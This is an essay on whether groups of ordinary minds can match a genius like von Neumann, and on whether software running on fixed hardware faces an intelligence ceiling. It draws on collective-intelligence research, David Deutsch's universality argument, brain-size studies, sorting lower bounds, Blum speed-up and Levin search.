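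Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) got nearly the opposite result. In three studies with 312 people, members' own IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and taking turns had no measurable effect. They concluded that a group's intelligence depends mostly on how intelligent its members are.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) then combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, far more data than Bates and Gupta had. They found strong support for a collective factor, and how the members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. However, Woolley co-wrote the paper, so it was not a fully independent check. There is also reason to expect this result even if ability matters a great deal, because measures of how people work together come from watching the group at work, so they naturally follow the group's results more closely than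 a test each member took alone.

All these studies are about why some ordinary groups do better than others, so the dispute tells us little about exceptional people. Even if Woolley and her colleagues are right that ability explains little within the range they tested, that range contained few people of very high ability and probably nobody like von Neumann. The low correlation therefore cannot show how a well-run group would compare with him. It does support the narrower claim that changing how people work together can improve their results without changing the people.

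### Diversity against ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), and supported it with a computer simulation and a theorem.

The simulated problem is to find the highest of 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each solver has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, for example 2, 5 and 11. It checks the number 2 places ahead, then 5, then 11, and moves whenever it finds a higher number. It stops when none of the three steps leads higher. There are 1,320 possible solvers, since the order of the steps counts. A solver's ability is the average of the numbers it stops at. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and they continue until none of them can find a higher number.

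Ten solvers picked at random beat the ten best by about two points on a 100-point scale. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and get stuck in the same places, so they could seldom help each other. A random group used a wider variety of steps and could usually get further.

The theorem takes this to an extreme by assuming that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best answer, another kind can improve on it, and that the pool is very large, with many copies of every kind. As the pool grows, the top solvers all become copies of the single best kind, and ten copies get no further than one. In a sufficiently large random group, wherever one member gets stuck, another can improve on the answer, so the group always reaches the best one.

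In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem needs a further assumption to be true. She argued that the repaired theorem is almost trivial, because the conclusion is built into the premises. It compares a group that must succeed by assumption with a set of clones that must sometimes fail. In her view, it has no bearing on whether diverse groups of real people do better than able ones.

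Her criticism of the theorem is hard to answer. The simulation still illustrates a real problem, that adding able people who all think alike gains little, and Wei Dai's copies of von Neumann would share it. But neither the theorem nor the simulation helps to decide whether average people can match someone far abler. All the solvers check three places at a time, so none is far abler than the rest, and they all recognise a better answer whenever they land on one. People who say that average physicists could never have found general relativity also reject the assumption that someone can always make the next improvement.

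### Team size in science

Real science does involve people of very different ability working for years on problems that matter. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, 2019) compares large and small teams using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects.

Each paper's score depends on how later work cited it. If later papers cite the paper but not its sources, it has probably replaced those sources as a starting point. If they cite both, it has probably extended existing work. The score is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its sources, minus the number that cite both, divided by the number that cite at least one of the two. If 60 later papers cite the paper but not its sources, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the sources, the score is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4.

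This score fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, by 70 percentiles for papers and 30 for patents. Choice of topic explained only a small part of the decline. Most of it remained when the researchers compared the same people's work in small and large teams, so the decline was not simply due to more original scientists preferring to work alone.

Einstein predicted gravitational waves by himself in 1916. The paper announcing their first detection, a century later, had about a thousand authors. No individual could have built the detectors, but it is far from clear that a thousand people would have helped with the prediction.

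A paper with a long reference list gives later authors more opportunities to cite one of those references, which lowers the paper's score, and large teams may write longer lists. The same scientist may also join a large team when she wants to develop an existing idea. So the finding does not prove that adding people makes a team less original, but it suggests that the growth of research teams mainly helps scientists develop existing ideas.

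### Where groups do better, and what nobody has tested

Groups most reliably beat their best member when members can combine partial answers and recognise a good idea as soon as someone proposes it. This was possible with the letter codes and with many of the chess positions, where anyone could try to refute a suggested move. Groups also do well when the work divides into separate pieces or needs knowledge that no one person has.

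Estimating a quantity is a middle case. AI Impacts describes a 1924 study in which the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was better than individual guesses, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Averaging cancels random errors but not shared ones. Discussion can improve estimates further. In *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt suggest that talking to one another makes people individually more accurate, so the group doesn't need to work out who its best member is.

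Groups do worse when the work needs one coherent plan, or when members get in each other's way. In a 1938 study covered by the same survey, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. People who brainstorm aloud together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe showed in 1987 that this happens largely because only one person can speak at a time. Groups can also fail when the best answer is hard to tell from a merely plausible one.

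Almost none of this research compares average people with someone far more able. Such people are rare, and an experiment with a few hundred students will probably include none. The tasks are also short. An hour of puzzles gives average people no time to learn a new subject, divide up a large problem or build on one another's results over years, which are the main ways a crowd might make up for its lack of ability.

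Chess could provide a better test, because ratings already measure how far apart the two sides are. In a version that nobody appears to have tried, several thousand players, all rated near the median, would take a week over each move against a world champion, with no computers, opening books or expert advisers. If the crowd improved steadily as it grew and became better organised, that would support the view that enough ordinary thinking can match exceptional thinking. If it stopped improving at the level of a good club player, that would suggest that adding more players cannot close the gap.

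## David Deutsch's claim that every mind has the same reach

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that no AI or alien could understand anything that a human being is inherently unable to understand. His claim is about what people could understand in principle, whereas experiments on crowds measure what they manage in an hour or a few months. If he is right, one mind can be better than another only by being faster, having more memory or knowing more.

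Deutsch set out the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel opened his interview *David Deutsch* (2022) with this question and raised several objections after Deutsch restated the argument.

### The argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. A brain is a universal computer, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory.
2. Hardware therefore limits a mind only in speed and memory.
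3. Machines can extend both.
4. So no other mind can have a thought that a human with the right machines could not have.

People have extended their memories with pencil and paper for centuries. Deutsch expects that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Deutsch argues that even if some thoughts need special brain hardware, an artificial device could give a person the missing ability. An alien's brain might have a region that human brains lack for grasping certain ideas, much as a person might be born without whatever part of the brain produces love or mathematical insight. He reasons that any such region affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device could replace it by computing which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust.

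The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch thinks Rees is mistaken. He argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it. If they lack something no machine could supply, then part of the world has no explanation people could ever grasp, and he regards believing that as no better than believing in the supernatural. He told Patel that no experiment could refute his view. He holds it because every particular claim that something is beyond understanding seems to him a bad explanation. His argument is about which theories deserve belief, and it does not come close to proving his view.

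### Universal explainers

Being able to run any program does not make something intelligent. The Deep Dish's *Book review the beginning of infinity*, which is sympathetic to Deutsch, gives the example of a Game Boy, a handheld games console from 1989. A hacker can make it run any program, but it does not write poetry. A mind also has to create explanations, by guessing why something happens, looking for faults in the guess and guessing again. Deutsch calls a mind that can do this without limit a universal explainer.

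Deutsch thinks all people are universal explainers and no other animals are. Patel objected that a cat can work out how to open a door by climbing onto a worktop and jumping on the handle, even if it has never seen another cat do it. Deutsch answered that a cat inherits an extremely sophisticated program for jumping onto things, which also works in places cats have never been. Similarly, a wolf chasing a rabbit runs between trees arranged in a pattern it has never met. But a dog caught in a bush just shakes itself, he said, because it has no idea that making matters worse for a moment might free it. He added that telling a story round a campfire takes far less sophisticated programming than catching a rabbit, yet only people do it.

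Deutsch could seemingly explain any animal behaviour in this way. Patel had published an essay against him two weeks earlier, and its summary is that the theory "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid".

Deutsch thinks an AI could be a universal explainer, as humans are. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he would be convinced that an AI was one if it solved quantum gravity and explained why it chose that problem.

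Deutsch denies that there are higher kinds of mind, but he expects software to improve without bound, since software here includes knowledge. He argues that people can bring about any physical change that the laws of nature allow, if they know how. If some change were impossible no matter what anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature. It would have an explanation, which would be a law of nature forbidding the change.

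Deutsch would say that better software can do things that extra speed alone cannot, but that any mind can gain this advantage by learning. Someone who knows Newton's laws can plan a route to the Moon, while someone who reasons from Aristotle's physics can't, however fast she thinks, unless she first discovers better laws. But she can learn Newton's laws from a book, and then she can do everything with them that anyone else can.

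Deutsch says that creating knowledge indefinitely requires a continuing supply of energy, evidence and matter, with some of the matter used to build memory for the new knowledge. A single computer's memory would eventually fill up, which is one reason to expect a ceiling on fixed hardware. When Patel asked what would happen if the universe's matter were finite, Deutsch guessed that there is no such limit. He added that if there were one, people would still decide what to fill the available memory with.

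### Illiteracy and separated twins

Patel asked whether the village idiot could have invented the theory of quantum computing if he had wanted to. He cited a survey that put 21 to 24% of Americans at its lowest level of literacy, and said people at this level cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

Deutsch accepted that some people have brain damage that prevents them from learning these things, but he thought a quarter of the population was far too many for that explanation, and concluded that the rest lack the software. He compared them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's relatives, forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never meant to speak. Wanting to learn is not always enough, though, because new ideas have to build on what a person already understands.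 He thinks that people who cannot read a licence live in something like a different culture, and would have to learn much more than reading to join the one that produces quantum physicists.

Patel thought it strange that the same people would also choose worse-paid jobs and lower test scores. He suggested a simpler explanation, that they have less cognitive power. Deutsch replied that employers build workplaces around the abilities that educated people already have. A company with 5,000 doors could label each in a different language, but it uses one that most educated people read. An observer might then wrongly conclude that something in the employees' brains makes them all speak that language.

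This argument works fairly well for literacy. The survey tested people in English, so some of those at its lowest level could probably read well in another language. The argument works less well for children who share a classroom and a language and all want to do well, but still learn mathematics at very different speeds. Deutsch can say that they arrived with different ideas and interests, but he would need to show which ones matter.

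Patel next cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores he said have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly as close as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that some unknown feature of a child's appearance might affect how adults treat the child at the age of three or four. Identical twins would share the feature, so adults in different homes would treat them similarly. Patel found it implausible that researchers had missed a feature that parents respond to so reliably. Deutsch said that parents unconsciously take in an enormous amount about their children.

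He had given a better answer earlier in the conversation, when he said that genes can supply software as well as hardware. A person starts with this software but can change it later. A twin study may show that genes matter, but not whether they build faster circuits or give a child useful habits of attention that others could learn. Strong genetic influence also does not prevent large changes. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genes to be the cause.

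In this exchange, Deutsch claims that everybody can in principle reach the same ideas and that ordinary differences in ability come from knowledge and interests. The evidence from the twins counts mainly against the second claim. He could give that up and keep the first, because a slow universal computer is still universal.

He also accepts that people differ hugely in what they achieve in practice. An online post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes him as writing that one exceptionally creative person can be thousands of times as productive as most people. A difference of that size matters to anyone choosing between a thousand average researchers and one von Neumann, whether or not the thousand could have become von Neumanns with a different upbringing.

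### Brain size and intelligence

Patel's last piece of evidence was that skull size correlates with IQ at about 0.3. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere. He said that if you compare enough things, you will find, for example, that the number of films an actor made each year goes up and down with outbreaks of bird flu.

That is a good reply to someone who has searched through thousands of unrelated quantities, but scientists have expected brain size to matter since at least the early 1800s and have tested it many times. The first study to use brain scans found a correlation of 0.51, and later studies mostly found much less. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they varied which studies they included and how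 they analysed them, the results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to report strong correlations than weak ones, so 0.24 may be a little high.

A single large sample avoids some of these problems. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* gives a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and intelligence for 18,426 middle-aged and older people in UK Biobank, a British health database. The figure comes from *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which combined four mental tests into one measure of general intelligence. Patel's figure is therefore slightly high for brain volume. It is too high for measurements of the outside of the skull, for which an older analysis mentioned in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* found a correlation of about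 0.19.

Genetic studies have tested whether larger brains make people more intelligent or merely go with intelligence for some other reason. Children inherit genetic variants more or less at random, so if people with variants for larger brains also do better on tests, brain size is probably part of the cause. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* (2023) estimated the effect of the volume inside the skull on intelligence at about 0.22, where 1 would mean that the two rise exactly in step. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (2025) found a smaller effect, 0.13, for the surface area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It also found that intelligence affects surface area, with an effect of 0.31. The method can mislead if the same variants affect intelligence in some other way, but the connection is unlikely to be a coincidence.

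The correlation between brain size and IQ is also weak. At 0.24, it means that brain size accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. People with IQs as high as the rough estimate for von Neumann would, on average, have brains only about 1.4 standard deviations, or roughly 14%, larger than normal. Men have considerably larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that von Neumann produced far more than twice as much science as an average person, apparently without needing a brain even twice the normal size. Something other than brain size must explain most of his lead.

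Hardware could still explain why some people are more intelligent than others. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes a 2009 study in which people with more direct connections between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. But learning changes the connections in a brain, so this result fits both Deutsch's view and Patel's.

### Computing an answer and understanding it

According to Einstein's theory of gravity, Mercury's orbit turns slightly further each century than Newton's theory predicts. The formula for the difference uses only six numbers, including the mass of the Sun and the speed of light. A ten-year-old with a calculator and a list of instructions could work through it in a few minutes and get the right answer, 43 seconds of arc, or about one eighty-fourth of a degree. She would not know what the number measured or why it mattered. She wouldn't notice a mistake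 in the instructions, and she couldn't use the idea behind them to work out how the Sun bends passing starlight.

Yudkowsky makes the example more extreme by imagining an immortal person who never gets bored but cannot understand linear algebra. With a long enough paper tape, this person could simulate von Neumann by hand. The person still would not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse would be universal in the same sense. If universality were enough for a mind to reach every idea, the mouse would reach them too.

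Deutsch could agree about the child and the mouse, because he requires a mind to create explanations as well as follow rules. But the mathematics of universal computers covers only rule-following, so it then doesn't support his conclusion that every mind has the same reach. Nobody has shown that a mind able to invent some explanations can invent all of them, or can understand all those that others invent. The ability to create explanations might come in degrees, as most abilities do.

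Elsewhere in the interview, Deutsch himself separates understanding from computing. He says that if the laws of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could still understand its properties. If people can understand something they cannot compute, understanding is more than computing, and a brain that can compute everything might not understand everything.

Deutsch is left with the view that any supposed limit on understanding is a bad explanation. Some possible limits seem reasonable, though. People can keep only a few unfamiliar things in mind at once, and they cannot erase a lifetime of habits the way a computer loads a new program. A person might fail to understand an idea with a thousand interdependent parts, even with every part written on paper in front of her. Deutsch's solution is to connect extra memory directly to her brain. Patel doubted that this would be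 easy, but if it worked, the person would understand the idea by using more hardware. Deutsch's argument is about minds that can add as much hardware as they like, so it does not settle whether two different programs on the same fixed computer could understand the same things.

Time also limits what a person can work out. Someone who does one step of arithmetic every ten seconds, eight hours a day for fifty years, would complete about 53 million steps. A phone can do that many in less than a second. Deutsch accepts that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a large number of cities, would take a human longer than the age of the universe. He considers this a limit on speed rather than on what a mind can do. That distinction is important in the theory of computation, but it doesn't help someone who needs the route.

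### More knowledge on the same brain

Deutsch's view fits human history well. The first people to live near Oxford, where he works, could survive the winters only because they brought knowledge of fire and clothing. Their successors know how to make vitamin C in factories and extract oxygen from Moon rock. Yudkowsky points out that people developed agriculture, science and computers by building on earlier discoveries, without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their brain cells or rewrite their brains' basic methods.

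Deutsch takes this to show that the human mind was already capable of everything and needed only better ideas. But Yudkowsky thinks an AI could apply its discoveries to its own mind, which humans have never been able to do, and should therefore improve much faster than humanity has.

But human hardware has also grown, from about 500 million brains in 1500 to more than 8 billion now, not counting books and machines.

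A physics student in an examination hall gives a cleaner comparison with the people of 1500, because she has only a pencil and paper and no help from the other 8 billion people. Many people did a vast amount of thinking to find the methods she uses, but one ordinary brain can run them, so at least in this case, good software took far more thinking to discover than to use.

A person's brain cannot absorb improvements forever. A person needs about twenty years of education to reach the edge of one small area of physics, and other people have to know the rest. Patel asked whether the apparent slowdown in research over the past fifty years means that the easy discoveries are running out. Deutsch blamed changes in academic life, including a rigidity in theoretical physics that set in during the 1920s, and said that people could undo these mistakes. If the slowdown is also due to the growing amount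 researchers must learn, better institutions will help only up to a point.

### From apes to humans

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If the extra size explains why humans do physics and chimpanzees don't, a modest increase in hardware can bring an enormous gain. If better software explains it, most of the extra hardware may have been unnecessary.

Deutsch holds a very strong form of the software view. He guesses that someone with the right technology could put a complete human mind into an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its nerve cells. An ape has much less memory, but he doubts that people use all of theirs. During the interview, for example, he wasn't using his ability to drive or play the piano. He thinks the experiment would be highly immoral because it would create a person with a deficient brain.

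Yudkowsky also thinks that most of the difference is in the software, but his reasons come from evolution. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If a larger brain had been enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of humans, into a human, the change should have taken much less than the roughly five million years it did. He also notes that the change did not require a brain a hundred times larger, which counts against the idea that each step in intelligence needs many times more hardware than the last.

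Yudkowsky thinks brain size still mattered. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would save the energy. Instead, human brains grew over millions of years. Yudkowsky infers that better software made extra brain tissue more valuable, just as people may leave more lights on once they have efficient bulbs. This poses a problem for Deutsch's guess about apes. If an ape-sized brain could have run a human mind just as well, it is hard to see why one three times larger evolved, given the extra energy it needs. Perhaps evolution could not produce the compact version, or a larger memory was useful for other reasons.

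Others attribute most of humanity's advantage over chimpanzees to culture. A chimpanzee's discoveries mostly die with it, while humans can talk and write, so their knowledge accumulates across billions of people and thousands of years. On this view, the Moon landing tells us what a large population with language can do, and much less about how good a single human brain is. If a species can take the step of learning to pass on knowledge only once, we should not expect an AI with a better brain than ours to make a gain of the same size.

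Yudkowsky doubts that humans got most of the benefit of sharing knowledge as soon as they could share a little of it. He grants that this is possible. A thousand minds that pass on 1% of what they learn might overtake a hundred million that pass on nothing, but it does not follow that a thousand passing on everything would overtake a hundred million that pass on 1%. However, people had been speaking and writing for thousands of years before the printing press, and the industrial revolution that followed brought gains well beyond those of writing or speech. Culture also needs minds that can learn what it offers, and Yudkowsky doubts that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would understand linear algebra in a million years.

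The two accounts are hard to separate because brains and culture developed together, with better learners gaining more as culture grew richer. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a species can become vastly more capable with only a few times more hardware per head, but it doesn't show how much of that gain one human would keep if they had to start without anyone else's knowledge.

It also gives little idea of what a still larger brain could do, because brains made of nerve cells have physical problems as they grow. In most mammals, the cells get bigger and sit further apart, so signals take longer to arrive unless the fibres between the cells become thicker. Scientific American reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles the energy it uses but makes signals only about 40% faster. Primates have an advantage because most of their brain cells stay small as the brain grows. According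 to the article, a human brain weighing 1.4 kilograms has about 100 billion cells, while a rodent brain scaled up in the usual way for rodents would have to weigh 45 kilograms to hold as many.

Making the cells even smaller would not help much. Cells send signals by opening tiny channels in their surface, and heat makes these channels open at random. The thinnest fibres in the brain probably send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist quoted in the article, expects diminishing returns from bigger brains rather than a hard limit.

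Human brains have not grown in recent evolutionary history. Childbirth may have stopped heads from growing further, though Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people. Since brains stopped growing, people have had to improve their thinking by learning more, organising themselves better and building machines to do part of the work.

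## A mind run by hand: why fixed hardware sets a ceiling

Deutsch's argument is about minds that can add hardware whenever they need it. A mind whose hardware never changes while its program improves is easier to think about if we imagine the hardware as a person running the program by hand with a pencil.

### The clerk's room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined someone who knows only English, alone in a room, following English instructions for handling Chinese characters. To people outside, the room seems to contain someone who understands Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle wanted to show that computers only manipulate symbols by rules and cannot understand language, even in principle.

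The Foresight Institute's *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*, a short online post, uses the same room for a different purpose. The post is unsigned, but its author is probably the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Hall was president of the institute, a Californian group interested in future technology, in 2009 and 2010. In this version, the clerk runs an AI program that keeps rewriting itself to become more intelligent. The room may acquire more cards and files, but the clerk never works faster. The author asks whether the program's intelligence must eventually stop rising.

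The author guesses that the clerk is about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times too slow to compete with a person. At the low end of the usual estimates, a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A clerk doing one operation a second without ever sleeping would need about 32 million years to work through one second of thought.

A better program gets more intelligence out of each operation. The author measures this by dividing intelligence, including speed, by operations per second. If this ratio could rise without limit, it would eventually rise by a factor of 10¹⁵, and the clerk's room would think as fast as a person. The author considers that clearly impossible and concludes that the ratio must have an upper limit.

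The post doesn't explain why it is impossible, but part of the reason is the time it takes to read the question and write the reply. Suppose each is 100 characters long. If reading or writing a character takes one operation, even a perfect program needs 200 operations, which would take the clerk more than three minutes.

That limit is real but extremely remote. The original program would need 10¹⁶ operations for ten seconds of thought before replying, so cutting that to 200 operations would be a fifty-trillion-fold improvement. If software improved threefold every year, as image recognition programs have by some estimates, this would take about 29 years.

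With enough cards, the clerk could reply almost that quickly. Somebody could write replies to every possible 100-character question in advance, and file them so that each character of the question leads to the next drawer. The clerk would then find the right card in 100 steps. But with a 30-character alphabet, the room would need about 10¹⁴⁸ cards, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Somebody would also have to work out all the replies. People often use memory to save time on a smaller scale, as when a child learns that 7 × 8 is 56 instead of adding up eights. The claim that the room could never think in real time therefore depends on a limit to its memory, which fixed hardware imposes but the post does not.

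The clerk argument also applies more clearly to speed than to quality. It shows that a given reply needs some minimum number of operations, but not that there is a limit to how good a reply could be after 32 million years. One version of the program might spend that time producing a remark about the weather, and a later version might spend it proving a famous conjecture. The argument doesn't rule out even later versions proving ever harder theorems in the same time. The author avoids this problem by treating intelligence and speed as one quantity, as if a program that can produce better replies could always produce ordinary ones sooner.

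### Counting the programs

Fixed hardware also limits how good a program can be. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel asked Christiano, an AI safety researcher, whether intelligence has an upper bound. Christiano compared this to asking whether strength has one, since both come in many forms. But he said that for a fixed amount of computing, there must be a smartest program. If the machine can do 10⁴⁰ operations, for example, there are "only finitely many" ways to use them, so one of them must be best by any given measure.

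A program is a string of zeros and ones, and a machine that does a fixed number of operations can read only a limited part of it. The rest can't affect what the machine does, so only a finite number of programs differ in what they do. If we run them all on the same test, one or more will get the highest score.

A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold about 128 billion zeros and ones. The number of ways to arrange them has about 39 billion digits, but the number of possible programs is still finite, so a program on that laptop could not keep replacing itself with a better one forever.

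People who expect large gains from software accept that fixed hardware sets a ceiling. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that AI research done by AI systems could make software improve faster and faster. They concede in a footnote that fixed hardware can run only a finite number of algorithms, and that progress must slow as software nears the limit. But they see no good reason to expect the limit to be only slightly above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers. They point out that humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent one possible.

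This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the number of possible programs, which doesn't show how good the best one is. The same laptop can hold just as many programs for predicting the toss of a fair coin, and on average none of them will be right more than half the time.

Which program is best also depends on the test. If the test is a fixed list of 1,000 questions, a program that only stores the 1,000 answers would get full marks but be useless for anything else. A test of intelligence would need many more possible questions than the machine could store answers to. Somebody would also have to decide how much each kind of question counts, because the program that is best at proving theorems might not be the best at negotiating.

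### Limits that mathematicians have proved

For some narrow tasks, mathematicians can prove exactly where the limit is. Suppose a program has to put ten items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2²¹, or 2,097,152, orders. That is too few, so every method needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a method in 1959 that never needs more than 22 for ten items, so no future program can improve on its worst case, whatever the hardware.

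The same calculation works for the earlier list of a billion names. A crude program sorts it in about 10¹⁸ comparisons and a good one in about 3 × 10¹⁰. The minimum is about 2.8 × 10¹⁰, so the crude program could be improved 35-million-fold, while the good one can save only about 5%.

A program can get round this limit by using an operation other than comparison. For example, it could put each name into a pile by its first letter, then split each pile by the second letter. A proof like this applies only to programs limited to certain operations, and programmers sometimes find a different operation that works.

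Exact limits are hard to find even for tiny tasks. *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* (2011) describes what was then the smallest unsolved case of sorting. Counting the possible orders of 16 items shows that at least 45 comparisons are necessary, but Ford and Johnson's method takes 46. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (2022) proved that 46 are necessary, which disproved a conjecture by Donald Knuth, who wrote the standard reference work on algorithms. A related problem is to find the item of a given rank without sorting the rest. *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons* (2026) solved one case, but it is still unknown whether finding the eighth smallest takes 28 or 29.

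The uncertainty is much greater for more useful tasks. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives the example of multiplying two square tables of numbers, which is most of what a computer does when it runs a language model. If the tables have 1,000 rows and columns, the standard method takes about two billion arithmetic steps. Any method must take at least a million, because the result has a million entries. Mathematicians know methods that take fewer steps than the standard one on large enough tables, but nobody knows whether a method could need only about ten million. As far as anyone can prove, the remaining improvement could be slight or a thousandfold.

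### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems that allow inputs of any size have no fastest program, as the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967. The Foresight Institute post ends with the author's hunch that every well-defined problem has an optimal algorithm, which is false for these problems. Weisstein's *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* gives one version of the result: for any program that solves the problem in time T, there is another whose time is roughly proportional to the logarithm of T. On a large enough input, that could mean a few thousand steps instead of 10¹⁰⁰⁰. There is then a still faster program, and so on without end.

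Van Emde Boas explained in *Ten Years of Speedup* (1975) that the proof uses a problem built for the purpose. The designer starts with a numbered list of all possible programs and goes through the inputs one by one. Whenever a program on the list answers too quickly, the designer makes the right answer differ from that program's, which strikes the program off the list. Finding the right answers requires checking which programs get struck off and when, and the checks on the earliest programs take the longest.

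But the designer strikes each program off at most once, and further checks on it waste time. So a faster solution can skip the first hundred programs and keep a table of the few answers they affected. A still faster solution skips the first thousand and keeps a larger table. There is always a faster solution, because it is always possible to skip more programs.

Blum's theorem still leaves a limit for problems of a fixed size. Running times are whole numbers of steps, so the time for any particular input cannot keep falling forever. Each new program beats the last only on inputs above a certain size, and van Emde Boas noted that a program that becomes faster only beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice. The tables also have to fit in memory, so improving forever would require unlimited hardware.

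The theorem is little help to a self-improving program for two further reasons. First, Blum proved that no general method can produce the faster program from the slower one. In the construction above, nobody can tell in advance how large the table has to be. Second, the problems are artificial, and Van Emde Boas thought it highly unlikely that problems constructed this way would also be interesting mathematical theories.

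### Searching through every program

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a single program that is, in one sense, nearly as good as the best possible program for a huge range of problems. It works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two prime numbers that multiply to a given product. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives an upper limit on the time the program needs.

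Levin's method runs all possible programs side by side and checks everything they produce. Each additional bit of length halves a program's share of the time. Hutter describes a simpler variant that gives every second step to program 1, every second remaining step to program 2, and so on. The clerk could do this without knowing anything about the problem.

If the best program is n bits long and takes time t, including the time to check its answer, Levin's method takes at most 2ⁿ × t. The slowdown factor, 2ⁿ, stays the same however large the problem gets. But for a program of only 100 bits, about as much information as 12 typed characters, the factor is about 10³⁰. A calculation that takes the best program one second could take Levin's method 4 × 10²² years, about three trillion times the age of the universe.

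The factor also gives a rough value for insight. Each bit of the right program that the searcher already knows halves the search, so knowing 50 bits, or about six characters, shortens it by a factor of about 10¹⁵, which equals the clerk's entire disadvantage. Enough speed can in principle replace any amount of insight on problems like these, but nobody could build a machine fast enough to make up for not knowing a method that fits on one line.

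Hutter found a way to reduce the factor to 5. His method spends a tenth of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time. It spends another tenth working out which of these has the best guaranteed time on the current input, and the rest running that program. It avoids the difficulty Blum found because it ignores any program without such a proof. But it may have to check all the shorter proofs before it finds a good program, and Hutter calls his estimates of the delay "tremendous". For a proof of 1,000 bits, his formula allows for more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

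### Whether a program can keep improving itself

A program may get stuck long before it reaches any of these limits. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", some AI researchers' name for the belief that a machine could improve itself indefinitely. They call it a fallacy because for decades, programs designed to do this began well and then stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. The best-known examples are Douglas Lenat's programs AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko, which could also revise its own rules of thumb.

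Hall asks whether there is some level of ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this level universality, by analogy with universal computers. If humans built a human-level AI and it built another, that would not be enough to show universality, because each generation would only have matched the last.

A fixed computer can run only a finite number of programs, so its software can't improve without limit. But Hall is interested in limits on learning other than speed and memory, and he says people feel like slow universal computers with short tapes. In practice, his question for fixed hardware is whether a program would stop improving far below the hardware's ceiling, as AM did, or get close to it.

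A program could also keep improving for a long time and gain little. If its first revision raises its score from 100 to 110, and each later revision adds half as much as the one before, the score never reaches 120. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for processes that quickly fizzle out as well as for explosive ones. Christiano thinks gains from software research will level off at some point on any given level of hardware.

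One reason to doubt universality is that all known minds seem to reach a limit. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but Hall is confident they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Humans learn quickly as children and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Another reason is theoretical. Every learner needs some bias about what to expect, and a strong bias makes it learn faster but restricts what it can learn. Any learner fast enough to be useful may therefore have to be limited.

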